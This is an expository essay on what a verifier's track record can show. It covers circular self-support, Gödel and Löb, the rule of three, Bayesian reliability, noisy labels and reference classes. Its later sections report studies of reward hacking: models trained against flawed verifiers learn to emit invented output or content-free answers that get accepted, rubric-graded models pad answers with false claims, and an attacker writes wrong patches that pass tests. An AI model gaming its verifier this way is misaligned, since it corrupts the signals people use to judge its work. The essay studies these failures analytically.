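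The table applies this to Roxanne's gauge. It assumes that a working gauge is always right, that a broken one shows one of its five readings at random, and that Roxanne considers all five fuel levels equally likely unless the row gives other information.

| What Roxanne observes | Chance if the gauge works | Chance if it is broken | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads "full" | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
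| Its reading matches the level she inferred from that reading | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It reads "full" when she was already 90% sure the tank was full | 9/10 | 1/5 | 4.5 |
| Its reading matches an accurate dipstick | 1 | 1/5 | 5 |

If the odds that the gauge works start out even, ten matches with the dipstick would raise them to about 10 million to 1, while ten matches with the gauge's own readings would leave them even. In the row with the ratio of 4.5, the evidence comes partly from whatever made Roxanne think the tank was full, such as a memory of filling it.

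A verifier can still provide evidence about itself through a test that it might fail. If a proof checker accepts proofs of both a statement and its negation, we know something is wrong without using a second checker. We can also give a grader the same answer twice. A grader that tosses a coin will agree with itself half the time, while a good, consistent grader always will, so agreement favours the good grader over the coin-tosser by a likelihood ratio of 2. But a grader that accepts everything also agrees with itself every time. The likelihood ratio between that grader and the good one is 1, so the test can't be used to distinguish them.

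### The defence of circular support and its price

Despite the Roxanne case, several philosophers defend some circular support. Alston argues that a person can be justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her because it looks that way and she has no reason to doubt it. She relies on her eyesight in practice, but she does not first have to be justified in believing that it is reliable. If this is right, she can collect many such beliefs, find that they are mostly true, and become justified in believing that perception is reliable.

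Alston supports this with a regress argument against the stricter view that seeing a tree justifies belief only when combined with a justified belief that such experiences are reliable. By the same reasoning, that combination would need a further justified belief that it is reliable, and so on. If people may stop at some point, he asks, why can't they stop at the experience itself?

Alston also accepts limits to what a circular argument can achieve. It cannot persuade someone who really doubts perception, because that person will doubt the premises too. Nor can anyone justify a belief by argument, then justify every premise, and continue until nothing remains unexamined. Anyone who tries this with perception soon has to use the reliability of perception as a premise, which makes the argument circular in the ordinary logical sense. He concludes that complete reflective assurance is impossible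 for any belief, but he thinks people can have justified beliefs without it.

Ernest Sosa divides knowledge into two levels. Animal knowledge requires only a true belief from a reliable source, while reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of one's sources and their reliability. A person can use animal knowledge to argue that perception is reliable, and the conclusion then helps turn it into reflective knowledge. Cohen and Van Cleve object that this is still too easy, since the reasoning takes the same steps as before.

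Michael Bergmann argued in 2004 that circular support for a source can be harmless for someone who neither doubts the source nor has reason to, but is useless once the source's reliability is in question. This fits how people treat their own eyesight. Circular support offers little to someone deciding whether to rely on a verifier, because that person is already asking whether the verifier is reliable.

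*Reliabilism, bootstrapping, and epistemic circularity* says reliabilists must either accept that their theory permits circular reasoning and argue that this is less bad than it seems, or deny that the theory permits it. The paper reports problems with every version of the first reply.

But the defence would support bad sources equally well. Alston himself recognised this in a 1993 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its practitioners can use its track record to show that it is. He compared the argument to offering "a stone instead of bread". People who ask which sources to trust want to separate the good from the bad, and this kind of argument can be made for both.

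A verifier that accepts everything also has a perfect record if its own verdicts are the standard. Alston may be right that the user of a good verifier can gain a justified belief from a record judged this way, but the user of a bad one has an argument that looks the same.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

A similar question has an exact answer in mathematics. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A proof assistant's logic must at least be consistent, because in standard logic a contradiction lets the system prove every statement, including false ones. Consistency does not guarantee soundness, since a consistent system can still have a false axiom.

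Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is about whether a system can prove its own consistency. It applies to every system that meets these conditions:

- It is consistent.
- A program could list its axioms and check its proofs.
- It contains enough arithmetic to represent its own proofs as numbers and to derive basic facts about them.

A consistent formal system cannot prove the standard statement of its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. The logics of Lean, Rocq and HOL Light all contain more than enough arithmetic. The logician Dan Willard constructed much weaker consistent systems that do prove their own consistency, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product.

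Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. For any statement P, if a system that meets the last two conditions proves "if this system proves P, then P", it also proves P. The argument uses a statement S that the system can show to be equivalent to "if this system proves S, then P". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a statement exists.

1. Suppose the system proves S. It can then verify that proof, so it also proves "this system proves S". Combining this with S gives P. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if this system proves S, then it proves P".
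2. By assumption, it also proves "if this system proves P, then P". Putting the two together, it proves "if this system proves S, then P". This is equivalent to S, so it proves S.
3. Having proved S, the system can verify that proof too, and so it proves P.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is the false statement 0 = 1. A system that proved its own consistency would prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and would therefore prove "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

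Löb's theorem means that a proof assistant's logic cannot prove in advance that whatever it proves will be true. A mathematician who trusts Lean believes that if Lean's logic proves an unsettled conjecture, the conjecture is true. Lean's logic can prove this conditional only if it can also prove the conjecture.

Even without these theorems, a system's proof of its own consistency would not reassure anyone who doubted the system. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. At best, a consistent system would be equally able to give the proof, so the likelihood ratio would again be 1. For a system with as much arithmetic as Lean's, the proof would show that the system is inconsistent, because no consistent system of that kind can prove its own consistency.

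### Harrison's verification of HOL Light

One way to get around Gödel's theorem is to prove a system consistent from stronger assumptions. John Harrison, who created the proof assistant HOL Light, did this in *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). HOL Light's kernel is only about 400 lines of code. Harrison wrote a detailed model of its rules inside HOL Light, used sets to define what it means for a statement to be true, and proved that the rules derive only true statements from true statements.

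He could not do this for the whole logic using only that logic, so he used a stronger system for the proof than the one he was examining. In one version, he removed the axiom of infinity, which asserts that an infinite set exists, from the logic under examination and proved the rest consistent using all of HOL Light's ordinary logic. In another, he proved the full ordinary logic consistent using that logic plus an extra axiom, which asserts that a much larger infinite set exists.

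Neither proof would satisfy someone who doubts the logic itself. Anyone who thinks HOL Light's axioms might be contradictory has at least as much reason to worry about the same axioms with another one added. A stronger system could prove that larger set consistent, but proving the stronger system consistent would require an even stronger one, which is a mathematical version of the regress objection.

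The work gives better protection against ordinary mistakes in the rules, such as a substitution rule that confuses two variables with the same name. A rule like that can lead from a true statement to a false one, so Harrison would probably have got stuck when he tried to prove it sound, whereas Roxanne's procedure had no comparable way to fail. Suppose he had a 90% chance of finishing the proof if the rules were sound and a 5% chance if they were not. Finishing it would then multiply the odds that the rules were sound by 18.

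HOL Light also checked Harrison's proof, so a bug in the kernel could have let a bad step through. But the proof would have had to trigger that particular bug, which is unlikely if its author was not looking for one. Checking the proof with a different program can reduce the risk further. Harrison's proof also left out the part of the kernel that lets users introduce new definitions, and his model did not match the running code exactly. Later projects such as Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, extended the proof to definitions and to the code itself.

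## What a record of correct verdicts can show

A track record avoids the circularity of bootstrapping when something other than the verifier determines which verdicts were right. Suppose mathematicians have found the mistakes in 3,000 wrong proofs, and a verifier has rejected all 3,000. Its false acceptance rate may still be above zero, since a verifier that accepts one wrong proof in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of rejecting them all.

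### The rule of three

If a verifier errs on a share p of cases and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets n of them right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which it falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is that after n independent cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. So 3,000 error-free cases support a rate below 1 in 1,000, and 30,000 support a rate below 1 in 10,000. For a 99% bound, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single error among the n cases raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

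The 95% means that a verifier with an error rate above 1 in 1,000 would have less than a 5% chance of giving 3,000 verdicts without an error. It is not the probability that this particular verifier's error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Only wrong candidates count towards the false acceptance rate, so if one test candidate in ten is wrong, a tester needs 30,000 candidates to get 3,000 that count.

Short records support very little. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example in which a dye that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, while a new dye has caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the new dye's reaction rate could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old dye.

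### The chance of an error on the next case

Someone deciding whether to rely on the next verdict needs a probability of error, and the rule of three gives only a bound. Bayesian methods give a probability, but they require a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible error rate before anyone looks at the record. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean cases, each rate p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of a clean run at that rate. The chance of an error on the next case is the weighted average of p, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

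∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

After 3,000 cases without an error, the chance of an error on the next one is 1 in 3,002 by Laplace's rule of succession, about a third of the rule-of-three bound of 1 in 1,000.

The uniform prior is hard to believe in most cases because it implies, before any testing, a 50% chance that the verifier is wrong more than half the time. Other priors give quite different answers from the same record, as the case of the new dye shows.

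| Prior for the reaction rate | Chance that the next patient reacts, after 167 who did not |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.59% |
| Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, which favours rates near 0 and 1 | 0.30% |
| Average of 0.15%, the old dye's rate, with a 95% chance of a rate below 0.75% | 0.022% |

The highest figure is 27 times the lowest. A clean record is strong evidence against high error rates but barely helps distinguish between very low ones, so the answer depends heavily on how the prior divides its probability among those low rates.

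Assuming a pessimistic error rate for a verifier can make a conclusion less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The verifier here was the screening test, and about one baby in 250,000 had the disorder it indicated. If the test's false positive rate were zero, Casey would certainly have had the disorder. With the rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000, the probability was about 2%. Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior based on medical advice, which gave an average false positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a probability of 5.3%. Using the pessimistic bound therefore more than halved the estimated chance that Casey was ill. Winkler and colleagues recommend being candid about the whole range of possible rates instead of entering a worst case into further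 calculations.

### One failure in a billion hours

A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in that system over 30 years.

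Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system required to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Waiting for one failure would take 1,141,550 years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would be too few for a good estimate.

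Testing still takes too long when faults are repaired as they appear. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required level, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less.

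Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and treated all rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is then t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and it would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of lasting a billion more.

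A more favourable prior can make up for limited testing, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. Suppose engineers want a 50% chance that the software will run for a million hours without failing, and can test it for only 1,000. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a prior that gives 50% after a failure-free test already gives 45.8% before it, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

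Regulators have mostly responded by not requiring a numerical failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidelines that set no numerical requirements for software errors because no available method could justify enough confidence in the results. They also report that British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2013), a talk on safety arguments, says testing can in practice support only a weaker claim, around one failure in 1,000 demands.

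A verifier can sometimes do better, because its errors are counted per verdict and it may work quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month could meet the airliner requirement after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A program that checks 1,000 candidates a second could get through 3 billion in 35 days, enough for a bound of one false acceptance in a billion. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must determine whether each answer is correct. No group of people could do that for 3 billion hard candidates.

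### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference limits how much a convenient prior contributes to the result. Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011 for assessing safety-critical systems. The assessor states only a few probabilities that she can defend, such as a 90% chance that the error rate is below some value. The method then reports the worst result that any prior consistent with those statements gives after the tests.

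Suppose an assessor can justify only the claim that there is a 90% chance the verifier's error rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior consistent with that claim puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other 10% just above it. A run of correct verdicts is almost equally likely at both rates, so under this prior she remains 90% confident however long the run is.

If she can also defend a 50% chance that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the record starts to help. The table shows the new worst prior and its result after 3,000 clean cases.

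| Error rate | Prior probability | Chance of 3,000 clean cases | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 93.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 1.3% |

Her confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 rises to 98.7%. This increase depends on the second statement, for which she needs separate evidence, such as an analysis of the code.

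This caution can greatly increase the number of clean cases required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many clean cases would justify 99% confidence that software would handle its next 46 cases correctly. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior that fits those three probabilities requires 46,861 clean cases. It puts nearly all its probability on a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200, at which software could pass a fairly long test and still fail afterwards.

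The worst-case prior also depends on the claim, so the prior that is worst for a claim about the next 46 cases may not be the worst for a claim about the error rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that reusing a worst-case prior for a different claim leads to unjustified optimism.

Winkler and colleagues' objection to conservative inputs applies here too, because a worst-case figure is a poor estimate of how often a verifier errs. The figure is still useful for showing how much of a favourable estimate comes from assumptions nobody has defended. In Salako and Muhammad's example, someone with 4,602 clean cases can claim 99% confidence only by defending the detailed shape of the uniform prior, which few people would want to do.

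### New cases, related cases and changed verifiers

All these calculations assume that future cases will come from the same mix as past ones. If 1% of future candidates are of a kind missing from the record, and the verifier wrongly accepts them all, its error rate will be at least 1%, however long the record. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to predict its reliability at one site from tests at the other. A producer can also change the mix deliberately, by searching for cases the verifier gets wrong.

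Cases must also be independent. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 test questions by changing the numbers in 30 problems, and the verifier gets either every version of a problem right or every version wrong. The tester then has only 30 independent cases, and the 95% upper bound on the verifier's error rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Rerunning a deterministic proof checker on the same proof adds no evidence.

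Even a small doubt about whether test results are independent can change what a run of successes shows. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considered a nuclear protection system that should fail on at most one demand in 10,000. They allowed a 5% chance that successes and failures tend to cluster, and applied conservative Bayesian inference. As tests without failures accumulated, confidence that the system met its target rose and then fell towards zero.

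The fall comes from the most extreme kind of clustering, in which every result repeats the one before. A system with a failure rate of p then passes the whole test with probability 1 − p, whatever the test's length. If results are independent and the failure rate is above zero, a clean run becomes less likely as it gets longer. A very long clean run is therefore evidence of clustering, and the worst prior pairs clustering with failure rates above the target. Few assessors would hold that prior, and in Salako and Zhao's preliminary work the effect seems much weaker if the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults. But a tester who wants to count millions of cases as separate evidence needs some reason besides a longer run of successes to think they are independent.

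Finally, the verifier must stay the same. When developers repair a fault, they may introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini say that the possible harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. They cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after a repair, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to discard the old record, including the failure. With a uniform prior, the tester in the 46-case example would then need 9,229 cases in total instead of 4,602.

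A language-model grader can change less visibly, if its provider replaces the model but keeps the name. The old verdicts should then count towards the new model's record only if there is reason to think the two models behave alike.

### Scoring a verifier needs known answers

To score a verdict, someone has to know whether the candidate was right. Engineers call the source of this judgement a test oracle, and Salako and Zhao list a faulty oracle as one reason unreliable software can show a long run of successes. Testers of a verifier usually rely on human experts, answer keys or another program, any of which can be wrong.

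If the verifier and the label give different verdicts, at least one of them is wrong. If they give the same verdict, both may be. This leads to a simple limit:

verifier's error rate ≤ rate of disagreement with the labels + error rate of the labels

Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong and the verifier agrees with every label. By the rule of three, the rate of disagreement is below about 3/n, where n is the number of cases, so the tester can claim only that the error rate is below about 3/n + 1%. This limit is 2% with 300 cases, 1.1% with 3,000, and 1.001% with 300,000. More cases from the same source will never bring it below 1%. A verifier that agrees with every label repeats all the labels' mistakes, so its own error rate is 1%.

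A perfect verifier would look worse, because it would disagree with 1% of the labels. The tester could try to subtract the labels' error rate from the disagreement rate, but would need to know the labels' error rate very precisely. If the verifier and the labels err independently and disagree on 1.1% of cases, the verifier's error rate is about 0.1% when 1% of the labels are wrong, about 0.2% when 0.9% are wrong, and zero when 1.1% are wrong.

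Testers can instead recheck only the cases where the verifier and the labels disagree, which takes much less work than rechecking everything. This finds cases where only one of them is wrong. It cannot find the mistakes they share, which are likely when a proof contains a subtle error that both a human reader and a language model trained on human writing miss. Suppose experts label 5,000 wrong proofs and mistakenly mark 50 of them as right, and the verifier accepts the same 50. The testers see no disagreement on these proofs and record no false acceptances, although the real rate is 1%. When few of the candidate proofs are right, a 1% rate can mean that half of the accepted proofs are wrong.

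A tester can be more certain whether a proof is correct by planting errors. For example, the tester can take a proof that is almost certainly right, change a sign in one line so that a step fails, and see whether the verifier detects the error. But planted errors may be easier to detect than the ones producers make themselves, so the tester gets more reliable labels with a less realistic mix of cases.

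Another weakness of records from ordinary use is that people notice false rejections more readily than false acceptances. A programmer whose correct code fails a test has a reason to investigate, but if incorrect code passes, she moves on to the next task. People seldom recheck accepted work because they use the verifier to avoid checking it themselves.

The rule of three can allow for errors that go unnoticed. If q is the chance that a false acceptance would have come to light, a record of n accepted candidates with no known errors gives a bound of about 3/(nq) on the share that are wrong. Suppose people recheck 1% of accepted candidates and spot half of the errors in those, so q is 0.5%. A million accepted candidates with no known errors then give the same bound as 5,000 would if every error came to light, and as many as 600 of the million could be wrong. If 100 were wrong, there would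 be a 61% chance that nobody had found any.

Aviation has better records in this respect because air crashes are hard to miss. Rushby noted in a 2013 talk that software had caused no plane crashes, and that there had been enough flying to support a failure rate below 1 in 10 million hours, perhaps even 1 in 100 million. Flight-control software later contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019. A false theorem has no such visible effect and can remain in use until someone happens to contradict it.

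### One verifier with several records

Even when the labels are right, a verifier may have a different record on each kind of case. Suppose testers give a language-model grader 10,000 wrong answers and get these results:

| Kind of wrong answer | Number tested | Falsely accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Short proofs | 1,900 | 19 | 1% |
| Long proofs | 100 | 10 | 10% |
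| All | 10,000 | 37 | 0.37% |

For a user who wants to check a long proof in topology, the grader's overall false acceptance rate of 0.37% is a reasonable figure to cite, but the 10% rate for long proofs looks more relevant. If five of the long proofs were about topology and the grader rejected all five, she could also say that it has never falsely accepted a proof like hers. With only five cases, though, the 95% upper bound on the false acceptance rate is 45%. A narrower class resembles her case more closely but provides fewer cases from which to estimate the rate.

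This is the reference-class problem, which the logician John Venn described in 1866. Every case belongs to many classes, and the grader's record can differ between them. The topology proof may also have been written by a particular language model, use an unusual definition and run to 80 pages. The overall figure is the least useful to her, because it depends mainly on how much arithmetic the testers included. If they had tested equal numbers of each kind, the same grader would have had an overall rate of 3.7%.

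The problem is worse for a new verifier, which has no record and must be judged by the records of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building software to land an aircraft automatically is similar to building software that carries out a pilot's commands. They found no convincing measure of similarity that could answer this. Even if all the projects were alike, under a uniform prior a development team that had succeeded ten times out of ten would still have a 1 in 12 chance of failing next time.

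To choose between the classes, the user needs to know what causes the verifier's errors. If a grader loses track of definitions in long texts, she should judge a long proof by the grader's record on long proofs. If a proof checker applies the same few rules to every step, whatever the subject, she has reason to combine its records on algebra and topology. A table of past verdicts can only suggest the causes of errors, so she has to learn them from how the verifier works.

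## When past performance stops applying

Even a record from the right class of cases can go out of date. The candidates may change while the verifier stays the same, as when a user moves a grader from one language model's answers to a newer model's. The producer may also search for wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, so even a verifier with a very low error rate can pass one wrong candidate after another.

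### When the cases change

As AI improves, the cases a verifier judges change without anyone intending it. Gupta and Joshi report a study of a language model that graded answers without an answer key. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepted rose from 32% to 83%. A plausible reason is that a strong model's mistakes look more like correct work. Anyone who had accurately measured the grader on a weak model's answers would have greatly overestimated its ability to catch a strong model's mistakes.

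Rule-based answer checkers get worse in a safer way, by rejecting more right answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such checkers, which use hand-written rules to compare a model's final answer with an answer key. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set of problems. The share of right answers accepted fell as the models got stronger, because strong models solve problems whose answers can be written in more ways. Someone who uses such a checker on a newer model can still rely on the answers it accepts, but it will reject more right ones.

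### A producer that keeps trying

Suppose a verifier has a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, and a producer submits n wrong candidates that are independent and of the same kinds as the test cases. The chance that the verifier accepts at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Wrong candidates submitted | Chance of at least one false acceptance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
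| 30,000 | 95% |

A verifier's track record may be accurate, and its error rate per candidate is the same however many candidates a producer tries. But the chance of at least one false acceptance grows with the number of tries, and a producer that discards its rejected candidates shows the user only the one that passed. To keep that chance below about 1% over 10,000 tries, the verifier would have to accept no more than about one in a million wrong candidates. By the rule of three, a tester would have to see it reject about 3 million wrong candidates without a mistake to support that rate.

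A producer that learns from the verdicts needs fewer tries to find an answer that the verifier wrongly accepts. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts only answers that combine four features, and each feature independently appears in one answer in ten. A producer trying at random would find all four about once in 10,000 tries. If the verifier returns a score that rises with each feature, the producer can find one feature, keep it and look for the next, which takes about ten tries per feature, or 40 in all. A verifier that returns only "accept" or "reject" helps less, but after one false acceptance the producer can keep submitting similar answers. The verifier's false acceptance rate on that producer's work may then be close to 100%.

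Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment of this kind with the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An automated attacker tried to write patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt each, and on 28.5% when it could keep revising.

Developers of language models run a similar search whenever they train a model with a verifier. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each problem, the verifier scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, training can make those more common too, even if no one intends to deceive the verifier.

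Even a small experiment involves many tries. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models for 500 steps with 256 answers per step, for a total of 128,000 verdicts. If half of those answers were wrong, a verifier with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would make about six false acceptances before allowing for any learning.

### Errors that training can find

Whether training exploits a verifier's errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose the errors are random, so that they depend only on whether an answer is right. With a reward of 1 for each acceptance, a right answer then earns more on average than a wrong one by

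(1 − false rejection rate) − false acceptance rate

If both error rates are 20%, the difference is 0.6 instead of 1. Right answers still score higher, so the model can still learn, but from a weaker signal. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping the verdicts on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.85% to 72.02%. But another model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were flipped.

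Egashira and colleagues compared random verifier errors with systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. They used sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can always compute the right answer, and added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the models' final performance. Systematic false rejections had much the same effect, because the models learned to avoid the formats that the verifier rejected.

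Systematic false acceptances were worse. In one version, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right number. By about step 50 of training, it was accepting almost every wrong answer. Training then stalled because the method learns by comparing the rewards of different answers to the same problem, and those answers all earned the same reward.

In other versions, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Accuracy was 85.6% under a correct verifier. It levelled off at 64.3% when the word usually came before sound reasoning, and fell to 0.6% when the model associated the word with invented computer output. In the second case, the model had learned to produce the invented output along with the word, including the bad arithmetic.

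A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start of training can still lead to a worse model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong numbers that the verifier accepted, by allowing errors in only one direction. The verifier made fewer false acceptances at first, but the trained models did worse than with the full range, apparently because the reward pushed them towards consistent overestimates or underestimates.

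These were artificial faults in a simple task, and real false acceptances do not always become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.20. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps. Training reinforces an error only if the model produces it often enough.

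### The record of learned verifiers

Learned verifiers depend heavily on their records, because nobody can read a neural network's rules and prove them sound. Developers usually collect answers with human labels and measure how often the verifier agrees with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) did this for a large group of language-model judges, using 1,994 items that three people had each labelled. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

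kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two graders who each accept half of all answers would agree half the time by chance, which gives a kappa of 0. If they agree on 90% of answers, their kappa is 0.8. The human annotators had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another, and GPT-4.5 reached 0.806. The study's "human-like" category included several judges with lower scores, one of them at 0.753.

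Such a figure is good evidence that a judge can replace a human annotator on similar items, but much weaker evidence of how well the judge will choose between answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. When used to pick the best of several answers to each question, the judge achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. In a smaller test, the correlation was 0.70, but the judge found the best of four answers only 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

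A judge can get a high correlation by recognising which questions tend to receive good answers, but this doesn't help it choose between answers to the same question. Choosing the best of four answers is also a very mild form of search, and the producer doesn't learn from the result.

### Training against a learned verifier

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as optimisation against a verifier gets stronger. They studied reward models, which are learned verifiers that give a score instead of a yes or no. One reward model, the gold model, stood in for human judgement. They used its scores to train other reward models, the proxies, and then optimised language models against the proxies. As optimisation increased, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

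For a system that generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, they fitted the gain in gold score with the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The formula for reinforcement learning has a different shape but also rises and then falls.

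More labelled data improves a proxy slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and fitted the highest true gain with a + b√(log M). The largest set is 500 times the size of the smallest, but its √(log M) is only 40% larger. If the fit held beyond this range, getting the same increase in gain again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

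Huang and colleagues found that a verifier with a better record can even be the worse one. They used a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Further training on labelled examples raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%. They then trained a problem-solving model against each version of the verifier. To measure true progress separately from the reward, they had GPT-4o grade the model's answers to 1,000 questions at each checkpoint.

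With the original rechecker, the problem-solving model reached an average of 57.3% on mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for the rule-based checker alone. With the improved rechecker, it reached only 55.6% at its best. After about 450 steps of that training, the reward rose sharply while the grades GPT-4o gave the model fell, because the model had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the improved rechecker accepted.

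Another learned verifier stayed reliable throughout training, with rewards within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades. It gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an answer more opportunity to influence the verdict. They had also found this verifier the hardest to fool before training, so hostile tests predicted its performance better than ordinary accuracy did. However, one successful run is weak evidence for a whole class of verifiers.

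For open-ended questions, developers often give the verifier a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with two such verifiers, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both with a panel of three more capable language models. Every 25 training steps, they measured how many of the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met all three panel members rejected.

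| Verifier used in training | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

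The 83% agreement rate is an average over everything in the answers, but training concentrates on whatever earns new credit. By the end, about two thirds of the medical model's new credit was undeserved. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

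Even the strong verifier could not correct a poor specification. Panel members preferred the trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims.

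The panel may miss some of the same errors as the verifiers, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once. But the medical result with the weak verifier recurred when they trained two larger models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

### Faults in two coding benchmarks

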